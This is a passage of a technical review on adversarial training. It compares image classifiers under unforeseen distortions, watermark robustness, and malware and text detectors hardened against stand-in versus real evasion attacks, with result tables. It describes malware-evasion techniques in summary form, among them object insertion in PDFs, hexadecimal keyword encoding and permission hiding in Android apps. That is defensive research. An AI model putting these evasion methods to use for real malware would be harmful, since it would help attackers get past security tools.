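Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) later rebuilt the benchmark under the same title, with nineteen attacks, eight of which form the core test. Among the new attacks, Wood overlays a pattern of rings, Glitch shifts the color channels within horizontal bands, Kaleidoscope adds colored polygons, and Pixel makes the image blocky. The revised score is the average accuracy under attack. The table gives percentages on the full 1,000-category ImageNet for three versions of ResNet-50 and for DINOv2, a much larger model pretrained on unlabeled images.

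| Test attack | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training | ResNet-50, ℓ<sub>2</sub> training | DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 86.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 17.2 |
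| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 29.9 |
| Average of the eight | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 27.7 |

The averages combine very different results for different attacks. Training on ℓ<sub>2</sub> changes raised accuracy under the JPEG attack from zero to 39.7%, but did almost nothing against polygons or Gabor noise. It also lowered accuracy on undistorted images by 20 points.

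DINOv2 had the highest average accuracy on unseen distortions among the listed models, without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2, another large network with ordinary training, averaged 19.2%, even though an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack reduced its accuracy to zero. A medium-sized transformer trained against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks averaged 25.8%. Using a better model can therefore help as much against unseen distortions as training on a stand-in attack, and accuracy under ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks is a poor predictor of accuracy under unseen distortions. Even the best model on the list misclassified nearly three-quarters of the attacked images, at a strength that Kaufmann and colleagues chose so that people could still recognize the objects. These scores are from 2023, and newer vision models may well do better.

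### When two kinds of robustness conflict

If one stand-in attack covers too little, the defender can train on several. But Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this can't work in some cases, because resisting one attack requires features that another destroys.

Their example has two classes, labeled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label, say, 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each of which equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, one weak feature is almost useless, but their sum averages +200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

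An ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacker who can change every number by 0.04 barely affects the strong feature, but can reverse the sum by shifting it by 400. An ℓ<sub>1</sub> attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack but not the ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack, while one that uses the sum resists the ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack but not the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack.

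Every classifier has this problem. Suppose the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacker lowers all the weak features of the +1 examples, and the ℓ<sub>1</sub> attacker flips the strong feature of the −1 examples. Both groups now have a strong feature that usually equals +1 and weak features that average −0.02. Because the two groups are statistically identical, any classifier gives the same mix of answers for both, and its error rates on them add up to 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped. Averaged over the two attacks, the error rate is therefore at least 50%, no better than guessing.

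Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker result for ℓ<sub>∞</sub> noise combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

Training on several attacks did less harm with real images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate model for each attack. The exception was a model trained on MNIST against ℓ<sub>1</sub>, ℓ<sub>2</sub> and ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks together. It seemed robust to all three until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that don't use gradients, and its accuracy dropped to 52%. Training had left the model's errors in place but changed its gradients so that they no longer led attackers to those errors. This effect, called gradient masking, is a reason to test a defense with a different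 search method from the one used in training.

Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who splits the budget, for example by using half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation on the same image. On a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two ℓ<sub>p</sub> attacks is no more effective than choosing the more damaging attack for each image, and neural networks on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. But mixing ℓ<sub>∞</sub> noise with rotation was more effective than using either alone.

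### Limiting what a person would notice

A broader stand-in attack could avoid the need for a list. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training against every change too small for a person to notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximate it with a measure called LPIPS. It runs two images through a neural network, collects the normalized activations φ from all the layers, and takes the distance between them:

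$$d(x,\tilde x)=\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(\tilde x)\rVert_2$$

In a study with paid online participants, this distance agreed well with human judgments of how visible seven kinds of attack were.

The attacker may now produce any image x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. Gradient descent is harder here, because the boundary of the permitted set depends on a neural network and has no simple shape. The main attack, LPA, therefore replaces the strict limit with a penalty and looks for the image that maximizes

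$$L(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with distance outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a damaging image within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack in the usual training loop.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting model on ImageNet-100 against five attacks left out of its training: ℓ<sub>2</sub>, ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, JPEG, recoloring, and StAdv, which bends the image. They counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all five attacks. The model's accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for a model trained against ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks and 0.5% for one trained against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks.

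Dai and colleagues object that these attacks were hardly unforeseen, because the perceptual attack was the strongest of those tested and contained a large portion of the others. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves describe ℓ<sub>p</sub> and spatial attacks as almost entirely within the set of unnoticeable changes, and place visible changes, such as an adversarial sticker, outside it.

Dai and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10 fit this objection. They trained models with two perceptual limits, with and without their variation penalty, which trains a model to keep its internal values stable under attack. In the table, "all four" means ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, ℓ<sub>2</sub>, StAdv and recoloring, and the last column shows results against the perceptual attack LPA with a limit of 0.5.

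| Training limit | Variation penalty | No attack | StAdv | All four | LPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | No | 86.6% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 85.1% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | No | 71.6% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | Yes | 72.5% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

Without the penalty, the model trained at the smaller limit almost always failed against StAdv, and doubling the limit raised accuracy to 64.5%. This is probably because many of the bent images lie between the two limits, so only the wider training set included them. Perceptual training seems to work mainly by covering more attacks. That is useful to a defender, but it is little evidence of how a model would handle attacks the training does not cover.

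The variation penalty is better evidence of protection against distortions not used in training. At the smaller limit, it raised accuracy against all four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points. Doubling the limit produced a similar gain but lowered ordinary accuracy about ten times as much. However, the penalty also reduced accuracy against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> changes from 38.8% to 31.4%.

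The penalty also helped ordinary ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, accuracy against a similar set of attacks rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. On ImageNette, an easier set of ten ImageNet categories, accuracy against attacks rose from 25.7% to 31.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.6 points.

### Chains of edits

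Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built their stand-in attack from six types of image change. Five are everyday edits that alter hue, saturation, brightness or contrast, or rotate the image by up to 10 degrees. The sixth is an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> change. Their method, generalized adversarial training, applies all six to each training image in sequence.

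The order in which distortions are applied affects how often an attack succeeds. Against an ℓ<sub>∞</sub>-trained model on ImageNet, shifting the hue and then adding noise succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 64.6% in the reverse order. An attacker who adds noise last can fit it to the recolored image, whereas a later hue shift can disturb noise already in place.

Six edits have 720 possible orders, too many to try for every image. Hsiung and colleagues instead keep a table of weights, with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each edit, in which every row and every column sums to 1. They use it to search for a damaging order as follows:

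1. At each position, apply every edit separately and blend the resulting images according to that row's weights.
2. Compute how the loss on the final blended image changes with each weight, and increase the weights that raise it.
3. Rescale the rows and columns in turn until they again sum to 1.
4. Use a standard assignment algorithm to give each position one edit.

With only hue and rotation, for example, all four weights might start at 0.5. If the loss rises when hue has more weight in the first position, the rows may become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and the attack shifts the hue first. It then tunes the edits one after another with gradient descent, adjusting only the angle for rotation.

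Hsiung and colleagues trained one version of their model with random orders and another with orders from this search. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-10. The composed attacks in the last two columns use the search.

| Training | No attack | Hue | Rotation | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | Five edits composed | All six composed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 88.1% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
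| ℓ<sub>∞</sub> only | 87.0% | 70.8% | 79.5% | 53.5% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Perceptual | 82.4% | 64.3% | 74.1% | 41.2% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| All six, random order | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.3% | 42.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| All six, searched order | 82.1% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 46.6% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Training on the full chain worked well against the five everyday edits, but the model still misclassified most images when ℓ<sub>∞</sub> noise was added. Robustness to ℓ<sub>∞</sub> noise alone fell from 53.5% to 46.6%, a trade-off like the one Tramèr and Boneh found. On ImageNet, accuracy was 51.0% against hue changes alone, 38.9% against the five edits together and 11.8% when ℓ<sub>∞</sub> noise was added to them.

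Generalized adversarial training used all six operations, over the same ranges as the tests, so these results don't show whether the classifiers resist operations they weren't trained on. The shorter chains aren't new either, because each operation can be set to do nothing. A chain of hue, rotation and noise is the full chain with saturation, brightness and contrast left unchanged.

The adversarially trained models in the second and third rows did face unseen attacks, and both did worse than the undefended model. Against the five composed edits, the undefended model was 44.2% accurate, compared with 21.3% for ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training and 17.5% for perceptual training. The test allows any shift in hue, so many of the images are probably well outside the perceptual limit.

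Hsiung and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit depends on optimizing the attack. They took a larger ℓ<sub>∞</sub>-trained network that scored 8.1% against the five composed edits, and continued its adversarial training on images with random edits in random order. Its accuracy rose to 47.5%, compared with 67.8% for generalized adversarial training with random order and tuned strengths. Random edits produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Searching for the order helped less, raising accuracy against all six operations from 20.1% to 21.9%, and it increased the larger network's training time from 28 to 55 hours.

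### Edits that erase a watermark

In watermarking, a related problem, an encoder hides a string of bits in an image, and a decoder has to recover it after someone has compressed, cropped or blurred the image. Developers usually train the system with random edits. *Compositional Adversarial Training for Robust Visual Watermarking* (Satheesh, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice with a small network that selects each edit, based on the current image, to make decoding fail. The network controls the type and order of the edits, but their strength stays random. A bonus for variety keeps the network from relying on one destructive edit.

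They compared this with random edits at the same budget and measured capacity, the number of bits the decoder can reliably recover after an attack.

| Watermarking system | One edit: random training | One edit: adversarial training | Two edits: random training | Two edits: adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoSeal 0.0 | 81.1 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 86.0 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 106.4 | 125.6 | 96.1 | 108.3 |
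| PixelSeal | 56.2 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 107.7 |

Adversarial selection outperformed random training in every case, but took 20 to 30% more training time. The largest gain, 63.5% for PixelSeal with single edits, may be partly due to a weak baseline, since the same system with random training had far more capacity in the harder two-edit setting. The two-edit gains of 9 to 13% are more consistent and probably a better guide. The advantage held on photographs from a different collection, though this tested new images rather than new kinds of edit.

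Here too, improving detection after some edits can weaken it after others. For one image generator that adds the watermark as it creates the picture, Satheesh and colleagues raised detection after geometric edits from 38% to 72%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but detection after another group of edits fell from 95% to 86%. *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* (2026) reports that training on several difficult attacks at once limits robustness. It proposes handling adversarial attacks first, mainly by adjusting the encoder, and then optimizing the watermarked image itself against ordinary distortions and attacks that regenerate the picture.

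Satheesh and colleagues chained no more than two edits, because with three or more they had to either weaken each edit considerably or accept images too degraded to use. An attacker who wants a usable picture faces the same limit, so a defender may need to cover far fewer long chains of edits than are possible.

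## Do altered feature vectors prepare a malware detector for altered files?

An altered list of malware features usually matches no actual file, unlike an altered list of pixel values, which is still a picture. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested whether detectors can still learn from altered feature lists, using malicious PDF documents, most of which contain JavaScript code.

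To judge a stand-in attack, they harden two copies of the same detector, one on the stand-in and one on the real attack, then run the real attack from scratch against both. The stand-in is good if the copy trained on it withstands the real attack. The copy trained on the real attack shows how much protection was possible. Without it, a failure by the first copy could mean that no training would have protected that detector.

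### Four PDF detectors

A PDF file consists of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, that refer to one another and form a tree. The detector SL2013 checks which of 6,087 common paths through this tree a file contains. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a script that runs when the document opens. Hidost, the successor to SL2013, merges paths that mean the same thing and has 961 features. PDFRate uses 135 features of the content and metadata, such as file size and counts of certain keywords. Tong and colleagues tested PDFRate in its usual numerical version and in a binary version, which records only whether each number is zero. All four detectors are support vector machines (SVMs), which fit a boundary between two groups of examples.

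The real attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in the file itself. It makes 48 random variants of a malicious PDF, runs each one in a sandbox to check that it still does harm, and gets its score from the detector. It then makes new variants from the most promising ones, for up to 20 generations, and stops when the detector classifies a working variant as harmless.

The stand-in attack edits only the feature vector. It starts from the vector x<sub>M</sub> of a malicious file and looks for the vector x that minimizes

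$$Q(x)=f(x)+\lambda\lVert x-x_M\rVert_2^2$$

Here f(x) is the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious files, and the other term is a penalty for making changes. Flipping one binary feature adds exactly λ to the penalty. In most of the experiments λ is 0.005, so the attack would keep a flip that lowers the score from 0.800 to 0.700, but not one that lowers it from 0.700 to 0.697. The attack tries changing one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps, then starts again from other random points. Even after the detector is fooled, it keeps going until it has made the vector look as harmless as it can.

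With either attack, training runs in rounds:

1. Train the detector on the original files.
2. Attack malicious files from the training set and collect the resulting feature vectors.
3. Add these vectors to the training data, labeled as malicious, and retrain.
4. Repeat until the attack finds nothing new or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

EvadeML is slow, so Tong and colleagues ran it on only 40 training files per round. SL2013 took ten rounds, and EvadeML began to fail regularly against it only after the sixth. They then ran EvadeML against every detector on 100 malicious PDFs they had kept out of training. The table shows each detector's robust accuracy on those files.

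| Detector | Ordinary training | Trained on altered vectors | Trained on EvadeML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Training on altered feature vectors protected SL2013 and Hidost much better than no such training, but the vectors were still a poor stand-in for the real attack by the researchers' definition. EvadeML got 38 of 100 files past the SL2013 detector trained on altered vectors, and only 4 past the one trained on EvadeML. For numerical PDFRate, training on altered vectors worked slightly better than training on the real attack.

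Binary PDFRate needed no adversarial training, which surprised Tong and colleagues. A possible reason is that EvadeML can keep raising a keyword count by inserting more objects, whereas a yes-or-no feature stops changing after the first insertion.

Training SL2013 against a stronger simulated feature-vector attack did not close the gap in robustness. When Tong and colleagues cut λ, the attacker's penalty for changing features, from 0.05 to 0.005, robustness rose only slightly and accuracy on ordinary files fell noticeably.

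### Features the attacker has to keep

The stand-in attack is free to delete the malicious script from a vector. A real attacker can't do that, because the file would no longer do any harm. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it on its own would break the malicious function. They added one rule to the stand-in attack, where S is the set of conserved features:

$$\min_x\; f(x)+\lambda\lVert x-x_M\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i=x_{M,i}\ \text{for all } i\in S$$

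With this rule, robust accuracy against EvadeML rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. The likely reason is that the rule keeps the script in the attacked examples while less essential features change, so the detector learns to rely on the script. Without the rule, many examples labeled "malicious" contain no script, so retraining probably teaches the detector that a script is weak evidence.

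To find the conserved features, Tong and colleagues took working malware apart:

1. They deleted each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in a sandbox. If the file still did harm, the matching feature was not conserved.
2. They replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless PDF and ran the file again. If it still did harm, they dropped that feature too.
3. They merged the lists from different files. A feature stayed only if the files that could do without it numbered fewer than three times the files that needed it.

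For example, a feature that 10 files needed would be kept if 25 other files did not need it, but dropped if 30 did not. This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for binary PDFRate.

Ordinary statistics would not have identified the eight conserved features. When Tong and colleagues limited an SVM to the eight most useful SL2013 features, only three of them were conserved, and the SVM needed 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. Many features that separate malicious from harmless PDFs reflect an attacker's laziness, such as leaving out the author's name, and are easy for the attacker to fix.

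Conserved features are also not enough by themselves. A detector that used only the eight conserved SL2013 features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware when set to flag 4% of harmless files.

The effect of feature choice is hard to predict. Tong and colleagues repeated the training with only the JavaScript-related features, a shorter list that an expert might have chosen. This raised SL2013's robust accuracy to 100%, better than with the full list. Hidost's was 53%, which is worse than having no rule at all.

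The search for conserved features also partly overlaps with the test. The researchers found those features by deleting and replacing objects, and EvadeML deletes and swaps objects too. The constrained stand-in therefore reflects some of what EvadeML can do, so the test against EvadeML may overstate how well the stand-in works.

### The cost in false alarms

Training on altered vectors made the detectors less accurate on ordinary files. The drop barely shows in the usual summary measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which stayed at about 99% or above for all four detectors. AUC is the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

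But a mail service that scans a million harmless PDFs a day would raise 10,000 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it would have to operate well below that rate. At such low rates, Hidost caught significantly less malware after training on altered vectors. Numerical PDFRate had the same problem at false-positive rates below about 1.5%. Training on EvadeML did not reduce detection in this way, and it improved Hidost's detection at the lowest rates.

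Conserving features recovered most of the loss. AUC was about 99.8% for Hidost and above 99.9% for SL2013 and binary PDFRate. Small losses remained at very low false-positive rates.

### Attacks that neither detector had trained on

When Tong and colleagues tried other attacks, training on altered feature vectors did better than training on the real attack. This reversed the earlier ranking, which had made training on the real attack look like the better choice wherever it was practical.

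MalGAN, which works only on binary features, trains one neural network to imitate the detector and another to add features to malicious vectors until the imitation classifies them as benign. Against MalGAN, most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML fell to 0% robust accuracy, while every detector trained on the constrained stand-in stayed at 100%.

Mimicry+ makes a malicious PDF resemble the files that the detector scores as most harmless. Most of its files evaded the numerical version of PDFRate trained on EvadeML, but the versions trained on altered feature vectors remained robust.

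Reverse Mimicry hides a malicious script in a harmless PDF. It defeated most of the detectors trained on EvadeML and exposed a weakness in the conserved features, because it can put the script on a rare path that SL2013 and Hidost don't check. Even so, Hidost trained with the constrained stand-in caught nearly 20 percentage points more of these files than a detector that used conserved features alone.

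Tong and colleagues designed the last attack to defeat PDFRate's conserved features. It rewrites seven keywords, including /JavaScript, in a hexadecimal code that the PDF standard allows but their copy of PDFRate did not decode. The detector that used only conserved features caught none of these files, and the numerical PDFRate trained on EvadeML caught 30%. Both versions of PDFRate caught all of them when trained on the unconstrained stand-in, and the binary version caught 98% when trained on the constrained stand-in.

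The MalGAN result is the most dramatic, but it is weaker evidence than the others. MalGAN only alters feature vectors and never builds a PDF. Tong and colleagues still count it as a real attack because adding the matching objects to a file should be easy. The stand-in used in training could already add any feature except the conserved ones, so it covered most of what MalGAN does. Reverse Mimicry and the hexadecimal attack use real files that work differently from anything in training, so they are better evidence that the protection carries over.

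The comparison may also be unfair to EvadeML. Tong and colleagues used it to attack 40 files per round, while their general procedure attacks every malicious file in the training set, which here would be 5,586. Some of the advantage of altered vectors may come from having many more examples, which is one reason to use an attack that takes less compute.

Another likely reason is that EvadeML stops at the first variant that evades the detector. Its examples are therefore probably close to the detector's boundary, and a detector can learn to catch them without learning anything about files that look much more harmless. The stand-in attack keeps going after it evades the detector, so its examples cover more of the feature space where such files lie.

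In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues recommend the opposite policy, which is to train on changes that are possible in real files, and perhaps only on those, because training on impossible changes can make a detector less robust to other attacks. When they hardened a model from a commercial antivirus product this way, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0% within several rounds.

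This conflicts with the PDF results less than it seems to. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues want training to cover the full range of possible edits, whereas EvadeML supplies only the edits that one search program finds first. But their policy depends on a complete list of edits, so an attacker who uses an operation missing from the list could get around it.

### Text, botnets and Windows programs

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same question in three domains and got three different answers.

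In text classification, training on a stand-in attack gave partial protection against real attacks. The researchers trained the language model DistilBERT to classify film reviews, offensive tweets and news articles. The stand-in was DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, and the real attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms. The models trained for one round on clean text and four on attacked text.

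| Task | Real attack | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

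Training on typos helped in every case, but always less than training on synonyms. Training on TextFooler also protected well against PWWS, whereas the PDF detectors trained on EvadeML collapsed. But the two text attacks are similar, since both substitute synonyms. Every model's robust accuracy was below 50%, even after training on the real attack.

For botnet traffic, training on a simplified attack gave full protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained neural networks to detect three botnets, then attacked the networks with FENCE. For the Neris botnet, the undefended network detected none of the attacked traffic. Networks adversarially trained with either FENCE or PGD, which ignores FENCE's consistency rules, detected all of it. On ordinary traffic, AUC fell from 97.5% for the undefended network to 97.3% with PGD training and 96.6% with FENCE training.

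The other two botnets, Rbot and Virut, also reached 100%, from 85% and 71% respectively. These results are weaker evidence because the detectors were not very good to begin with. The Rbot detector had an AUC of 63.5%, where 50% is chance.

Training a Windows malware detector on altered feature vectors gave it almost no protection against altered files. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained their random forest on 1,500 altered examples from each attack, then tested it with AIMED. They also tried MoEvA2, with and without its rules about how the features relate.

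| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered files | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2, with rules | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| MoEvA2, without rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

PGD added about half a percentage point, and both versions of MoEvA2 made the forest slightly worse. AIMED added 19 points and also raised accuracy on unaltered files.

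The stand-ins take little compute to make, but using more of them didn't make up for their lower quality. When Dyrmishi and colleagues raised the number of altered malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, robust accuracy against AIMED stayed flat. They also extended the typo training for text from 5 rounds to 20, and it never matched 5 rounds with TextFooler. They concluded that if a stand-in doesn't help on a small scale, using more of it won't help either.

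### The same test on Android apps

Android malware researchers now often treat altered vectors and altered apps as separate problems. For example, *DeepTrust* (2025) explains that the ELSA-RAMD benchmark scores them on separate tracks.

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), Berger, Dvir and colleagues repeated much of the PDF experiment on Android. They used the same definition of a good stand-in, the same kind of retraining in rounds and the same attack on feature vectors, which they call Coordinate Greedy. They also used 40 malicious files for retraining and 100 for testing. For comparison, they tried a cruder stand-in that sets randomly chosen features to their minimum or maximum until the detector makes a mistake.

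They tested three detectors. Drebin is an SVM with binary features, such as whether an app requests a particular permission or calls a particular sensitive function. Drebin-DNN is a neural network with the same features. MaMaDroid is a random forest whose features measure how often a call to one group of functions follows a call to another.

The real attacks were simple edits to the apps. Some encoded the names of suspicious functions or encrypted pieces of text in the code. Others changed the tags on permission requests so that Drebin no longer detected the requests. The attacks on MaMaDroid moved code from one part of the app to another. None of these attacks used the detector's scores, so they were all less adaptive than EvadeML.

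| Detector | Real attack | Ordinary training | Coordinate Greedy | Random changes | The real attack itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin | Encode function names | 65% | 80% | 69% | 90% |
| Drebin | Encrypt text | 80% | 78% | 85% | 92% |
| Drebin | Hide all permissions | 42% | 53% | 55% | 88% |
| Drebin-DNN | Encode function names | 77% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Drebin-DNN | Encrypt text | 84% | 84% | 83% | 84% |
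| Drebin-DNN | Hide all permissions | 61% | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid | Move code at random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| MaMaDroid | Move code using statistics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Berger and colleagues concluded that defenders can't rely on training with altered vectors. Their results for MaMaDroid and Drebin-DNN support this. The conclusion is too strong for the Drebin SVM, where both kinds of altered vectors usually helped, though much less than training on the real attack. Optimizing the changes made no consistent difference, and random changes often worked just as well.

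They also tested how well training on one real attack protects against another. On the Drebin SVM, training on hidden permissions improved robust accuracy by 9 to 46 points against all the attacks they tried. On Drebin-DNN, training on either of the code attacks reduced robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points when the attacker hid permissions. For MaMaDroid, training on either of the two attacks that move code protected against the other as well as training on that other attack did. As with text, training on a real attack helped most against other attacks that worked in a similar way.

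Berger and colleagues did not conserve any features, so their study repeats the part of the PDF experiment where altered vectors did worst and does not test the version that worked.

### Why the studies disagree

The results are hard to compare directly because the detectors started from very different levels of robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) criticizes evaluations that ignore this starting point. One way to account for it is to divide the improvement from training on altered feature vectors by the improvement from training on the real attack. For SL2013, this is (62 − 16) / (96 − 16), or 58%.

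| Detector | Real attack | Share of the possible improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDFRate, numerical | EvadeML | 104% |
| Hidost, with conserved features | EvadeML | 102% |
| Botnet detector (Neris) | FENCE | 100% |
| SL2013, with conserved features | EvadeML | 89% |
| Hidost | EvadeML | 71% |
| SL2013 | EvadeML | 58% |
| Text classifiers | TextFooler, PWWS | 12% to 56% |
| Drebin | Hide all permissions | 24% |
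| Windows malware detector (PGD) | AIMED | 3% |
| MaMaDroid | Move code | 0% |
| Drebin-DNN | Hide all permissions | −41% |

The type of feature explains only part of this. PDFRate, at the top of the table, and MaMaDroid, near the bottom, both use numerical features. The number of features fits the results somewhat better. Among the PDF detectors, protection improved as the number of features fell from 6,087 to 961 to 135. The Windows detector, where PGD failed, had 24,222. Bostani and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training works better on Android malware when the features are few and dense, provided the model and the attack suit each other.

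But the model matters too. Drebin, an SVM, and Drebin-DNN, a neural network, use the same features. Berger and colleagues trained both with Coordinate Greedy and tested them by hiding permissions. Drebin gained 11 points, while Drebin-DNN lost 11.

Constraints also have mixed effects. Conserving features greatly helped the PDF detectors, but the MoEvA2 rules didn't help the Windows detector, and PGD protected the botnet detector without any rules. The MoEvA2 rules make the numbers consistent with one another, but unlike the conserved features, they don't specify what the malware needs to do harm. A vector can satisfy every rule and still describe a program that nobody would write. Bostani and colleagues found that training on examples that correspond to real apps improves robustness only under some conditions, though it helps preserve accuracy on ordinary files.

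The strength of the stand-in attack probably explains more of the difference. In the Windows experiment, PGD could change each feature by at most 0.1, so it could not turn a 0 into a 1. Many of the features are binary and record whether a program imports a particular function. A decision tree trained on zeros and ones usually splits them at 0.5, so moving a feature from 0 to 0.1 doesn't change its output. Retraining on such values could even make the forest rely on detecting 0.1, which never occurs in these features in a real file. AIMED, by contrast, changed hundreds of import features outright.

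A higher limit would not have solved this by itself, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found that PGD's changes did not get larger when they allowed larger ones. Small changes were apparently enough to fool the neural network they ran PGD on. MoEvA2 had a different weakness. It changed almost nothing except how often each byte value occurs.

The MaMaDroid experiment may have had a similar problem. Berger and colleagues adapted Coordinate Greedy to numerical features by adding 0.01 at a time, while the real attack moved large amounts from one feature to another. In the PDF experiments, Coordinate Greedy flipped binary features completely and could flip any number of them, as long as the benefit outweighed the penalty for changing them.

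The botnet experiment was the easiest case in theory. PGD and FENCE had the same limit on the overall size of the change, but FENCE also had to follow extra rules, so PGD could make any change that FENCE could. Both attacks relied mostly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the changes and found that PGD's were close to FENCE's on botnet traffic but far from AIMED's on Windows malware.

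Repeated training may matter as well. Tong and colleagues attacked the detector again after each round, so later examples targeted whatever weaknesses remained. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained their forest only once, and the 6,000 examples in their larger test all targeted the original model. Bostani and colleagues generate new attacks during training, which may explain why they, unlike Dyrmishi and colleagues, find that more examples can help considerably. Retraining only once can't be the whole explanation, though, because one round of AIMED raised the same forest to 95%.

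Running Coordinate Greedy on the Windows detector for ten rounds would help separate these explanations. This attack needs no gradients, so it could target the forest directly and flip whole features. If robust accuracy against AIMED stayed near 76%, small changes and too few rounds would not be the main problem, and the most likely cause would be the features themselves or the choice of a random forest.

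## What happens when the attacker gains operations the defender did not train on?

An attacker can evade a malware detector with a new operation or with a new strategy, meaning a new way to choose and combine operations the defender already knows. For example, if the defender trained on files altered by inserting bytes and by renaming functions, then renaming functions and inserting bytes in five places would be a new strategy, and encrypting the program's text would be a new operation. When training on one real attack failed against another in the PDF and Android experiments, the attacks usually differed in both strategy and operations, so it is unclear which difference caused the failure.

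*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) studied attackers' strategies and capabilities separately, using Android malware. It first gave competing attackers the same set of capabilities and compared their strategies. It then hardened detectors against half of those capabilities and gave the attacker the other half.

### The same operations, different strategies

The operations in this study are fragments of code that earlier researchers took from harmless apps. The attacker inserts them into malware, which keeps working because the fragments only add code. In the hardening experiments, the detectors use 10,000 of Drebin's yes-or-no features. A fragment can switch features on but never off, and 3,143 fragments switch on at least one.

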